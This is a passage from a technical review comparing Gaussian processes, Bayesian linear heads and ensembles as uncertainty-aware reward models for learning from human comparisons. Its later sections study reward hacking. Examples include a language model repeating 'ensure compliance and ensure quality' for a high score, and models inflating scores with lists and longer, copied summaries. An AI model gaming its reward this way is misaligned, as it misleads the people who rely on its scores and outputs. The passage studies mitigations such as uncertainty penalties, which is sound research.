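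A Bayesian linear head also becomes more uncertain, but it still gives the same option the higher probability. In the earlier example with one comparison, the weight on the first feature had a posterior mean of 0.401 and a variance of 0.806. For two options that differ by 10 units of that feature, the best single fit predicts a 98% chance for the higher one. Averaging over the posterior gives 67%, and the prediction stays near 67% for larger differences because the mean and standard deviation of the reward difference grow in proportion. The linear head will do better than the GP if the feature keeps the same effect, and worse if the effect fades or reverses.

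Reward models built on language models can be badly overconfident on difficult data. Sun, Cheng and colleagues report accuracy and log loss, the negative of the log score, for each part of RewardBench. Always predicting 50% gives a log loss of 0.69.

| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary Bradley-Terry model | Five-member ensemble | PURM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7%, 0.18 | 96.1%, 0.17 | 96.4%, 0.15 |
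| Chat Hard | 48.8%, 1.04 | 50.2%, 1.03 | 50.2%, 1.02 |
| Safety | 75.3%, 0.52 | 78.6%, 0.47 | 76.8%, 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 94.0%, 0.38 | 96.4%, 0.36 | 96.3%, 0.35 |

On Chat Hard, all three models did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, a failure that an average over the whole benchmark would hide. PURM's log loss on Chat Hard equals that of a model that is always 85% confident and right half the time. Averaging five models hardly helped, which suggests that they made many of the same mistakes.

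Calibration can also be poor on data similar to the training data. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), which studies shifts in prompts and answers separately, found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.145 and an accuracy of 72.3% before any shift.

The answers that a reward model scores also change as a language model trains on its rewards. Zhai and colleagues measured this change by the KL divergence between the trained language model and its starting point. The uncertainty of an ordinary ensemble of adapters rose quickly up to a divergence of about 50, which made it hard to distinguish good answers from those of over-optimised models at 50 to 100. The uncertainty of their more diverse ensemble rose gradually over the whole range. It is therefore a better warning that answers have become unfamiliar, but the test doesn't show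 whether the error bars have the right width.

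## Accuracy from few comparisons and the choice of questions

Uncertainty estimates can also guide data collection. In active learning, an algorithm can save people's time by skipping pairs that the model already predicts well and asking about pairs whose answers would narrow the posterior most. A reward model's accuracy after 20 comparisons therefore depends on which 20 pairs the person compared as well as on the model. Some experiments that compare Gaussian processes with neural networks change both the model and the way questions are chosen, which makes their results harder to interpret.

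### Information gain

An obvious rule is to ask about the pair whose predicted choice probability is closest to 50%. This rule ignores the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Information gain takes it into account by measuring the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward function, in bits. Let p be the probability that a person picks a over b under one reward function drawn from the posterior, and let h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) be the entropy of the answer. The information gain is

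h(E[p]) − E[h(p)],

where both averages run over the posterior. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the reward function were known.

Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first item in each of two pairs. For the first pair, half of the posterior samples give a probability of 0.1 and the other half give 0.9. The answer has an entropy of 1 bit overall but only 0.47 bits under each sample, so asking is expected to provide 0.53 bits of information about the reward function. For the second pair, every sample gives 0.5, so the entropy is 1 bit both overall and under each sample, and the answer would provide no information about the reward function.

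A GP with a probit choice model needs no samples. If the reward difference has posterior mean μ and variance V, the information gain is very nearly

h(Φ(μ / √(2s² + V))) − √(c / (c + 2V)) × exp(−μ² / (c + 2V)), with c = 2π ln(2) s².

The second term replaces the entropy curve with a bell-shaped curve that follows it closely. Bıyık and colleagues give a formula of this form for robot rewards, but with c equal to π ln(2) s², half the value that follows from their own choice model. If the model knows for certain that people choose option a 86% of the time, asking again provides no information, but the printed formula gives 0.24 bits. This could have affected their experiments if their code contains the same constant.

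A Bayesian linear head also provides μ and V, so the formula applies with √2 s set to about 1.7, where the probit curve is close to the logistic. Ensembles, dropout and Monte Carlo methods instead compute p under each sampled network and take the two averages directly. Using few networks tends to underestimate the gain, because their average prediction is often further from 50% than the true posterior average. For the first pair above, eight networks drawn from the posterior would give 0.47 bits on average instead of 0.53, and five would give 0.43.

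### The expected utility of the best option

Information gain values knowledge about bad options as much as knowledge about good ones. This is wasteful if the aim is to find a single good design. The expected utility of the best option (EUBO), which Wang and colleagues credit to Zhiyuan Jerry Lin and three co-authors, instead favours pairs that are likely to contain a very good option:

EUBO(a, b) = E[max(r(a), r(b))].

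For a GP, with μ_a and μ_b as the posterior means and V as the variance of the difference, this equals

μ_a Φ(z) + μ_b Φ(−z) + √V φ(z), with z = (μ_a − μ_b) / √V.

Suppose two good options both have a mean reward of 2, and the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.5. Two bad options both have a mean of −2, and their difference has a standard deviation of 2. With the noise scaled as in the one-comparison GP example, the information gain is 0.10 bits for the good pair and 0.54 bits for the bad pair. EUBO is 2.2 for the good pair and −1.2 for the bad pair. Someone choosing the question with the higher information gain would therefore ask about the bad pair, while someone using EUBO would ask about the good pair.

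With an ensemble, one takes the larger of the two rewards in each network and averages these values across networks. This works only after the rescaling described earlier. Otherwise, a network with rewards ten times larger than the others' would dominate the average.

Wang and colleagues also change the rule to treat the two rewards as independent, so V becomes the sum of the two variances. This can overstate the expected maximum for similar options, whose rewards tend to be correlated. If two rewards have the same mean, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, the expected maximum is 0.13 above the mean, but assuming independence raises this to 0.56. The independent version still did better on most problems when the simulated answers contained noise. Without noise, the original rule did as well or sometimes better. Wang and colleagues suggest that networks fitted to noisy answers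 may contain false correlations, so ignoring correlation does less harm than relying on it.

### Gaussian processes that choose their own questions

In their 2020 paper, Bıyık and colleagues tested information gain on a simulated driving task with four features and a two-feature task in which a robot tosses a capsule into baskets. Their 2023 article added a swimming robot with ten features, which were averages of its raw positions, speeds and torques. A program answered up to 200 questions using a known reward and probit noise. The reward was either linear or quadratic in the features, and each experiment used five random seeds.

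When the true reward was quadratic, the GP predicted choices better than a linear reward model that also chose its own questions. When the true reward was linear, the more flexible GP needed more comparisons than the linear model. It caught up on the driving and tossing tasks, which had two or four features, but was still behind after 200 questions on the swimmer, which had ten. The team attributes the swimmer result to the larger number of features.

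With the same GP, choosing questions by information gain also beat choosing them at random, but this result depends on the test set. Random actions mostly produce dull trajectories, such as a car rolling back and forth, so the team picked test trajectories spread out in feature space. They warn that random questions could look as good or better with a much larger test set, because dull trajectories would then fill the test set as well as the training set. A spread-out test set makes sense if a planner may search the whole space, but it would be the wrong test for a robot that mostly encounters ordinary cases.

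Bıyık and colleagues ran another experiment, with 50 seeds, on finding the best trajectory. They drew the true rewards from the GP's own prior, so the model's assumptions were correct. One variant required every question to include the trajectory that the model currently rated highest. In the driving task, this variant did best early, but unrestricted information gain overtook it later, probably because the variant can neglect a region where the model underestimates the reward. The variant led for all 200 questions on the swimmer task, and the two methods performed about equally on the tossing task.

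The restriction also cut the time needed to pick each question from about 83 seconds with unrestricted information gain to 0.12 seconds with the variant. The unrestricted search covers all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 prepared trajectories, while the variant checks only 999. The calculation for each pair is fast, so searching a random sample of pairs would also save time.

The evidence from people comes from the mini-golf task. Ten people gave each of the eight targets a different score from 2 to 9, then answered 50 comparisons in shuffled order. Each of three methods received 15 answers, and the remaining five served as a test.

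| Method | Accuracy on test comparisons | Rating of the robot's final shot, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| GP, questions chosen by information gain | 74% ± 4 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| GP, random questions | 62% ± 6 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 62% ± 7 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The ± values are standard errors, and the GP with chosen questions was significantly ahead on both measures. The accuracy figures come from only 50 test answers in total. The linear model was unlikely to do well, since a reward that is linear in speed and angle always peaks at an extreme shot and cannot be highest for a target in the middle. The comparison between the two GPs is more informative because only the questions differed. Fifteen answers provide at most 15 bits, slightly less than the 15.3 bits needed to identify one of the 40,320 possible orders of eight targets. People seem to have rated the final shots fairly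 highly because a good shot requires knowing only which targets are near the top.

No neural network was tested, but small ones can learn from few comparisons. PreferenceEKF learned usable rewards from 68 simulated comparisons, and Wang and colleagues began with even fewer. Bıyık and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about small networks when they say that neural reward models typically need tens of thousands of comparisons, which would make them useless here.

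### An ensemble against a Gaussian process

Wang and colleagues study design problems in which a person cares about several measurable outcomes, such as a car's weight and its safety in a crash. A GP predicts the outcomes of an untested design, and a separate reward model scores them. In each round, the algorithm tests one design and asks for one comparison between outcomes it has already observed. The experiments varied only the reward model and the rule for choosing questions.

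The proposed reward model is an ensemble of eight small networks with a built-in assumption that improving any outcome never lowers the reward. To enforce this, the networks make every weight positive by passing it through an exponential function. Positive weights guarantee this property only if the activation function never decreases. Wang and colleagues chose Swish, which decreases for inputs below about −1.3, so the property is not strictly guaranteed.

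They compared this ensemble with a GP and with a BNN that also had positive weights but was fitted by variational inference. They used six test problems, with two to ten design variables and two to nine outcomes, and repeated each 20 times. Every run started with 10 or 20 comparisons. A formula gave the true reward, and the simulated person's choices were based on the reward difference plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

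Wang and colleagues measured success by regret, the gap between the highest possible reward and the best reward found so far. The ensemble generally had the lowest regret of the three, followed by the variational BNN and then the GP. On the one problem with a linear reward, a linear model did slightly better than the ensemble. The ensemble also had lower regret than the GP both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.5. On the vehicle-safety problem, where rewards span only about 0.6, that much noise makes the answers close to random. The GP did much worse there, while the ensemble could still benefit from the assumption that better outcomes mean higher rewards.

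All six reward functions were increasing, so the ensemble's constraint that rewards increase was correct in every test, which is a large advantage when data are scarce. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran the ensemble without the constraint. It did worse than the full version but still beat the GP, so the constraint accounts for only part of the lead. They did not test a GP that assumes increasing rewards. Such GPs exist, but Wang and colleagues note that one needs its kernel settings in advance and that it is unclear how to fit others to comparisons.

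The GP used ordinary EUBO to select questions, while the networks used the version that assumes independence. The rule that people may compare only observed outcomes also hurt the GP. Allowing questions about hypothetical outcomes improved its results, but it remained behind. The simulated person generally made more mistakes on the ensemble's questions than on the GP's, probably because the search with the ensemble reached good designs sooner. Its later questions then compared designs with similar rewards, where noise decides more of the answers.

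The GP took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds to fit on a laptop processor, compared with 3.5 to 5.6 seconds for the ensemble and one to two minutes for the variational BNN. None of these times would matter much in a project where testing a design takes a day.

### The accuracy and uncertainty tables

Wang and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted choices within random pairs. Each cell below gives the accuracy, followed by the average probability the model assigned to the option with the higher true reward.

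| Problem | GP | Monotonic ensemble | Variational BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ2 | 90%, 0.622 | 92%, 0.924 | 90%, 0.855 |
| VLMOP3 | 86%, 0.625 | 92%, 0.915 | 84%, 0.731 |
| ZDT1 | 92%, 0.674 | 96%, 0.951 | 94%, 0.911 |
| Vehicle safety | 82%, 0.630 | 86%, 0.863 | 86%, 0.848 |
| OSY | 82%, 0.640 | 88%, 0.878 | 88%, 0.886 |
| Car cab design | 84%, 0.658 | 96%, 0.951 | 94%, 0.911 |
| Average | 86%, 0.642 | 92%, 0.914 | 89%, 0.857 |

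The ensemble was at least as accurate as the others on all six problems, and this agreement is stronger evidence than the result on any one problem. Every accuracy is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50 test pairs per problem. If that was the test size, each accuracy has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the individual gaps are less certain than they look.

Wang and colleagues rank the ensemble's uncertainty quality best and the GP's worst using the second number, which is not a proper score because it rewards overconfidence in the way described earlier. A model that is always completely certain gets a score equal to its accuracy, and the ensemble's two numbers are almost identical in every row.

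The numbers give some information about calibration, because a calibrated model that is right with probability A must give the correct option an average probability between A² + (1 − A)² and A. At the GP's average accuracy, this range is 0.76 to 0.86, so its average probability of 0.64 shows that it was underconfident. The ensemble's 0.91 is near the top of its range of 0.85 to 0.92. A calibrated model could reach that value only if almost all of its predictions were close to 50% or 100%, so overconfidence seems more likely. The variational BNN's 0.86 is well inside its range of 0.81 to 0.89.

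A proper score, such as the log score, might rank the models differently. If each model's confidence were the same for every pair, the averages would imply a confidence of about 70% for the GP, 99.6% for the ensemble and 95% for the variational BNN. Their log scores would be −0.48, −0.47 and −0.37 respectively, putting the variational BNN first and the other two almost level. Real confidence varies from pair to pair, so these scores only illustrate how much the ranking depends on the measure.

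Wang and colleagues attribute the GP's poor result mainly to the undetermined scale of the reward. If they fitted the GP with the Laplace approximation, the bias towards small reward differences described earlier could also have contributed. Using held-out comparisons to rescale the reward differences might fix much of this underconfidence without changing the GP's accuracy.

### A Bayesian linear head that chooses its questions

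Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, compare a GP with a neural reward model that has a Laplace approximation over its last layer. The neural method draws a reward function from the posterior and takes the option that scores highest under it. It then picks the second option by a mixture of two criteria, one favouring a strong competitor and the other favouring the option for which the choice probability has the largest posterior variance. That variance behaves much like information gain. In the earlier example, it is 0.16 when the samples split between 0.1 and 0.9, and zero when they are all 0.5.

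The task was to optimise the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a long, curved valley. Both methods had a limit of ten hours.

| Inputs | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | The neural method's final error was 44% lower |
| 5 | 5 | The neural method matched the GP's final error 200 questions sooner |
| 10 | 3 | The GP ran out of memory after 650 questions, and the neural method completed 4,000 |
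| 50 | 3 | The GP was infeasible, and the neural method was still improving after ten hours |

Cercola and colleagues attribute the GP's difficulties to the cubic growth of its computations, but their datasets were too small for that growth to explain them. After 650 questions there are at most 1,300 distinct options, so the kernel matrix takes about 14 MB, and the machine had 13 GB of memory. On the two-input problem the GP averaged 850 questions in ten hours, or 42 seconds per question, although a modern processor can factorise a matrix with 1,700 rows in well under a second. The software or the search for the next question probably used most of the memory and time. The failures at 10 and 50 inputs are therefore evidence about this implementation, not about what a GP can do with several hundred comparisons.

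The results with two and five inputs are more useful because the GP did produce answers there. However, they come from one test function with five runs each, and the two methods also generated options differently.

The standard GP methods may struggle with many inputs partly because they search the whole space. In *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026) keep the GP but search near a good option. One of their methods chooses questions to reduce uncertainty about the slope of the reward at the current option, then takes a step uphill. With direct measurements, an algorithm can calculate this reduction before seeing the result. With comparisons, the posterior variance depends on which option wins, so the method averages over both possible answers, weighted by their predicted probabilities. Menn and colleagues report that local search helped most on complicated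 problems with many inputs, while global search remained competitive on smoother problems with fewer inputs. Some of the gap that Cercola and colleagues found may therefore come from the search method.

Their second experiment used a language model with 70 million parameters and no GP. Another reward model judged the comparisons in place of human annotators. After 1,400 comparisons, an ordinary reward model was 56.1% accurate on new pairs, and the Bayesian version was 59.7% accurate with its best setting, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 comparisons, the accuracies were 54.9% and 63.5%, from one run. The ordinary model got slightly worse with more data, which suggests that luck or unstable training affected the results. The best setting also changed between the experiments, and choosing it by test accuracy exaggerates the gain somewhat. Still, all five settings beat the ordinary model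 both times.

The error bars in that experiment covered only about 512 weights in the last layer, while training changed about 6 million. They therefore left out most of the uncertainty about what the network had learned, but choosing questions with them still seemed to help. Using the model to choose questions brought little or no gain with Gleave and Irving's ensembles or with PreferenceEKF. It clearly helped in the mini-golf study, but neither Gaussian processes nor Bayesian neural networks benefit from it reliably.

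Wang et al. and Cercola et al. simulated every choice. Bıyık et al. used real people, but fitted only GPs and linear rewards to their answers. None of these experiments shows whether GPs or Bayesian neural networks learn faster from the same inconsistent human comparisons.

### Evidence from direct measurements

Much more research compares GPs and Bayesian neural networks when an algorithm can measure the objective directly. The results may not transfer to learning from comparisons, because a measurement usually carries more information than a comparison and also gives the objective's scale. But they are relevant to how strong the GP baselines in the comparison experiments were, which those experiments leave open.

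Li, Rudner and Wilson (2024) compared several kinds of BNN with GPs for optimisation. According to *BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026), they found that BNNs matched GPs on certain problems and that infinite-width BNNs looked particularly promising with many inputs. The GP software they used has since improved, and their study predates a simple change to the prior. Doumont and colleagues repeated the comparison with the new version of the software.

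The change makes the prior favour length scales that grow with the square root of the number of inputs. This addresses the problem that may have limited the Matérn GP in Hirt and colleagues' controller study. If the length scale equals the square root of the number of inputs, the bell-shaped kernel gives two points at a typical distance in a unit cube a correlation of 0.92, whether there are 50 inputs or 5,000.

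Doumont and colleagues tested six problems with 60 to 6,392 inputs, using 20 random seeds and, for most methods, 1,000 rounds. The GP with the new prior did at least as well as the infinite-width BNN, and sometimes considerably better. Since an infinite-width BNN is itself a GP, this result compares two kernels and their priors. The comparison did not include finite BNNs. Doumont and colleagues claim only that there is no compelling evidence that finite BNNs beat a well-implemented GP on such problems, because existing comparisons used weaker baselines.

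Doumont and colleagues also found that recent reimplementations of the improved GP can perform noticeably worse than the original. A different algorithm won by a clear margin on each of three synthetic problems, so results from one function, such as Rosenbrock, are weak evidence of how the algorithms rank in general.

On problems with about 20,000 measurements, they also fitted the GP to only the most recent 100. This simple method was competitive with a sophisticated sparse GP. A similar window could keep a preference GP fast over thousands of questions, although old comparisons may be harder to discard because each one gives at most one bit of information.

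The new prior could matter a great deal for Cercola and colleagues' 50-input problem, but it probably matters less for Wang and colleagues' reward models, which have only two to nine inputs. Rerunning the 50-input test with the new prior, and with software that can handle more than 650 questions, would show whether the GP itself was the obstacle.

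## Optimising against an uncertain reward model

Engineers usually fit a reward model so that they can search for options with high scores. With a language model, the search can be best-of-n selection, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, or reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Either search can find answers that the reward model overrates. If the search goes far enough, scores keep rising while real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Reward hacking is a broader term for getting high scores in ways that people would not endorse.

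Yang and colleagues give an extreme example. When asked for a company that gives back to the community, a language model that had undergone prolonged reinforcement learning repeated phrases like "ensure compliance and ensure quality". The reward model used in training scored this response 7.1, while a larger reward model fitted to human preferences scored it −0.9.

### How selection favours errors

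Suppose the true rewards of possible answers follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. The highest-scoring of 500 answers then scores 4.3 on average, and half of that is error.

In this case more search still helps, because the true reward rises with the score. More search can do harm when a few answers have much larger errors than the rest. For example, the scores might be exact except that one answer in 1,000 has a true reward of −2 and a score of 5.

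| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 2.74 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 4.35 | −0.07 |

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls over-optimisation unavoidable because the reward is a learned model. In theory, a correct posterior would prevent it. If the score is the posterior mean, which is the average reward given the comparisons, the chosen answer's expected score equals its expected true reward, however hard the search. In the first example, the posterior mean of each reward is half its score, so the chosen answer has a posterior mean of 2.15, which is also its average true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this property in a proof. Over-optimisation therefore means that the score is not a correct posterior mean. The prior, the choice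 model or the approximation may be wrong, or the score may not account for uncertainty at all.

### A penalty for uncertainty

The standard remedy is to subtract k times the uncertainty from each score. The table applies this to three answers.

| Score and standard deviation | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 ± 1.5 | **2.0** | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 1.4 ± 0.4 | 1.4 | **1.0** | 0.6 |
| 1.0 ± 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | **0.8** |

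The first answer has the highest plain score, and the second has the highest score under a penalty with k = 1. The highest-scoring answer changes at k = 0.55 and again at k = 1.33.

If the posterior is correct, the first answer still has the highest expected reward. If the errors are independent, it also has a 65% chance of being better than the second. Someone who trusts the posterior and cares only about average reward should pick it. A penalty makes sense if bad answers do more harm than good answers do good, or if the posterior mean is too high for the unfamiliar answers that a search tends to find.

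Some teams subtract k times the variance instead. For Gaussian rewards, this is the same as maximising expected utility for a person with a fixed aversion to risk, since

−ln E[exp(−2kr)] / (2k) = mean − k × variance.

The right k then depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so k has to halve.

With an ensemble, another option is to use the lowest score from any member. If the members' scores scatter like Gaussian draws, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so using the lowest score resembles a penalty with k of about 1.2. With 20 members, the equivalent k is about 1.9.

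### Uncertainty relative to a reference answer

The error bar on an answer's reward includes uncertainty about a constant shared by all answers to the prompt, even though this constant doesn't affect which answer is better. Suppose the constant has a standard deviation of 2, and two answers have further, independent uncertainties of 0.1 and 1. Their total standard deviations are then 2.00 and 2.24. With k = 1, the penalty on the riskier answer is only 0.23 larger than on the safer one, whereas it would be 0.9 larger without the shared constant. Penalising variance instead avoids this problem if the constant is independent of everything else, because the constant then adds the same amount to both variances.

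A more general solution is to penalise the uncertainty of the reward difference between an answer and a reference answer to the same prompt. For a GP or a Bayesian linear head, this uncertainty comes from the model's formula for the variance of a reward difference. For an ensemble, it comes from the spread of the differences its members predict.

The choice of reference can change which answer the penalty selects. Suppose the reference is a poem that scores 0.9 ± 1.5, and the first of the three answers above is also a poem. Most of the uncertainty is about how much people like poems, so the two rewards have a correlation of 0.95. The first answer is then better than the reference by 1.1 ± 0.47, while the second is better by 0.5 ± 1.55. With k = 1, the penalty now selects the first. This is sensible if the user would otherwise get the reference poem, but not if the reference is arbitrary.

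The average of several answers is a less arbitrary reference, and some training methods already use one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes it, compares each answer's reward with the mean for a group of answers to the same prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the standard deviation of this difference for a linear head with a Laplace approximation, using the usual formula with the group's average embedding in place of a single reference answer's. If an answer's estimated reward is 0.5 ± 0.5 above the average, there is a 16% chance that its true reward is below average and that training on it pushes the language model the wrong way. The paper's own method, SignCert-PO, instead considers the worst case within a fixed distance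 of the fitted weights. Unlike the posterior covariance, that distance treats all directions alike, whether or not the comparisons provide evidence about them.

### Laplace-LoRA and best-of-n selection

Yang and colleagues tested uncertainty penalties with Laplace-LoRA, which applies the Laplace approximation to adapter weights. They followed the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges. The gold model labels the comparisons and later provides the true reward to check the results. Theirs had 7 billion parameters, and the reward model under test had 70 million. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

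Researchers often measure the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the original language model. For best-of-n selection, the usual formula is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 8.4 for n = 12,500.

With the ordinary reward model, the score of the chosen answer kept rising with n, but its gold reward eventually fell. Penalties based on Laplace-LoRA gave considerably better gold rewards. Penalising the standard deviation worked about as well as penalising the variance, though variance may have been slightly better at low KL divergence. Yang and colleagues penalised the uncertainty of each answer's own reward, so the constant shared by all answers to a prompt may have weakened the standard-deviation penalty. They plot the gains but don't state their size.

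An ensemble of separately trained reward models also did much better than a single model, and adding Laplace-LoRA to each member helped further. For this combination, Yang and colleagues assumed that the members' uncertainties are independent. Under that assumption, if five members each have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.45. But all five were trained on the same comparisons, so their uncertainties are likely to be correlated. The formula also leaves out the disagreement between the members' mean scores. Tuning k can correct the overall size of the penalty, but it can't replace the missing information about correlation and disagreement.

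The study is encouraging, but it used only one small reward model and no human judges. Its conclusion extends the claim to reinforcement learning, but its abstract and experimental design cover only best-of-n selection.

### Two ensemble studies

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used nearly the same design. Its main reward model started from the same pretrained network as the one Yang and colleagues tested. Five copies were trained on the same data, each with different random starting weights for the final layer and a different data order. In best-of-n selection, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, averaging the five scores still led to over-optimisation, but taking the lowest score or penalising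 the variance did not, even when selecting from 12,500 answers.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two conservative methods reduced it, but stopped it only when combined with a small KL divergence penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when training maximised their average score, but only about 20% with a variance penalty. The variance penalty therefore kept the language model close to answers on which the members agreed, though it could not ensure that the members were right.

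Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether agreement between ensemble members can be trusted. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. For summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful dialogue, they trained the reward models on human comparisons. The 25 reward models of each size had almost identical accuracy on data like their training data, but two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

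Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles that shared one. With the largest models and best-of-n selection of Reddit summaries, the summaries chosen by ensembles with different pretraining runs beat ordinary ones 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with a shared run and 85.3% for a single reward model. These win rates come from a still larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the errors. Conservative scoring rules generally did no better than the plain average.

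Neither type of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. In the human comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected dialogue answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning on the ensemble's average score, about half of the answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements, so the spread of their scores gave no warning.

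Coste and colleagues were more optimistic, but they used the same gold model to produce the labels and to evaluate the results. Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the trained language models' outputs and found problems that an average score can hide.

### Results since 2025

Newer studies mostly support penalties but calculate them differently. Sun, Cheng and colleagues used PURM, their reward model with a learned variance, in reinforcement learning. The language model's win rate peaked at around step 600 and then fell with an ordinary reward model, but it improved for longer with PURM's penalty. The penalty also led to a higher best win rate than any other method tested, including five-member ensembles. It is unclear why this worked, because PURM's overlap measure makes answers with unusually high scores seem certain, so the penalty does little to lower the scores of the most overrated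 ones.

They also found that the ensemble's uncertainty was about the same for ordinary chat as for less familiar data, such as legal questions. This is consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that ensemble members can agree on inputs far from their training data.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) directly penalises unfamiliar answers. It uses random network distillation, in which one network is trained to copy the outputs of another with fixed random weights. The copy is poor for inputs unlike its training data, so the copying error serves as the penalty. In tests with up to 512 answers, plain best-of-n selection deteriorated severely, while combining the reward score with the penalty worked better than using either alone at most values of n.

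*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative training on fixed data can amplify reward hacking when the model later trains on its own new answers. In that later stage, the language model was trained to maximise an ensemble's average score, and it quickly found answers that some members scored too highly but others did not. A penalty on disagreement between members can catch this kind of failure.

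Aouad and colleagues studied how much optimisation a set of comparisons can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward. The gain grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward models, the logarithm itself fitted about equally well.

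Their theory suggests that the allowed KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n selection, ten times as many comparisons would then support about ten times as many candidate answers. The theory also puts an upper limit on the gain. This limit holds however the reward model is fitted, so no GP or Bayesian neural network could beat it in their setting. But that setting assumes each answer's true reward is independent of the others, so a comparison provides no information about similar answers. Kernels and embeddings let a reward model learn about similar answers from each comparison, so the limit may be too low for real reward models.

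### Errors that all members share

Suppose each member of a five-member ensemble has an error with standard deviation 1, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.8. The standard deviation across the members' scores is then about 0.45, but the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.92, which would fall only to 0.89 with infinitely many members. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement removes little of the error that the members share, and a search for high scores favours outputs whose scores this error inflates.

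Ensemble members make some of the same errors partly because they share components. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads, whose members all use one embedding. Pretraining the members separately helps more, but it doesn't remove patterns in the human comparisons they learn from. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites failures common to every member as the reason such ensembles fall short.

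A Bayesian linear head can fail in the same way without an ensemble. Suppose people have compared answers of 100 to 300 words, and the fitted reward rises by 0.5 ± 0.05 for every extra 100 words. The model scores a 3,000-word answer above a 200-word answer by 14 ± 1.4. A penalty with k = 1 reduces the difference only to 12.6, and k would have to exceed 10 to reverse it. The comparisons determine the slope well between 100 and 300 words, but the model applies the same slope at every length.

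A GP with a bell-shaped kernel over length would instead return to its prior for the 3,000-word answer. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend research on methods that represent distance from the training data and cite Chu and Ghahramani's preference GP as one direction.

However, a GP over an embedding is more uncertain about an unfamiliar answer only if the embedding places it far from familiar ones. Suppose the embedding places a misleading answer a tenth of a length scale from a good answer whose reward is known exactly. With a prior mean of zero, the GP predicts that the misleading answer has 99.5% of the good answer's reward, with an error bar only a tenth as wide as the prior's. *Nonparametric Bayesian Optimization for General Rewards* (2026) notes more generally that a GP's variance covers uncertainty about values under a fixed model, but not uncertainty about whether the GP suits the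 reward.

### The missing test of Gaussian processes

No published study seems to have tested a GP with a bell-shaped kernel as a language-model reward model under comparable optimisation pressure. *RewardUQ* reviews uncertainty methods for such models, including ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations, but lists no GPs of this kind. The closest evidence is the Laplace-LoRA study, because linearised Laplace is a GP with a kernel built from the network's gradients. That kernel does not make rewards return to the prior mean far from the data, so the study provides little evidence about whether such a return helps.

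Two other kinds of experiment come close. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) compares several GP posteriors with a single best-fit reward in a game where a robot can act or defer to a person. A robot that ignores uncertainty never defers, and the paper concludes that even an approximate posterior is better than none. However, the game tests deference rather than a search through thousands of options for the highest score. The mini-golf study did optimise a GP reward, but over only two features. People also answered new questions as the GP learned, so the next answer could correct an overrated shot. In the best-of-n experiments, by contrast, the comparisons were fixed before the search began.

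The missing experiment looks feasible. A full GP with one row per comparison needs a 17 GB matrix for 46,000 comparisons, about as many as Coste and colleagues used. Computing error bars for all 12.5 million answers would take less than a day on the server assumed earlier. Coste and colleagues report spending about 700 GPU hours generating and scoring that many answers.
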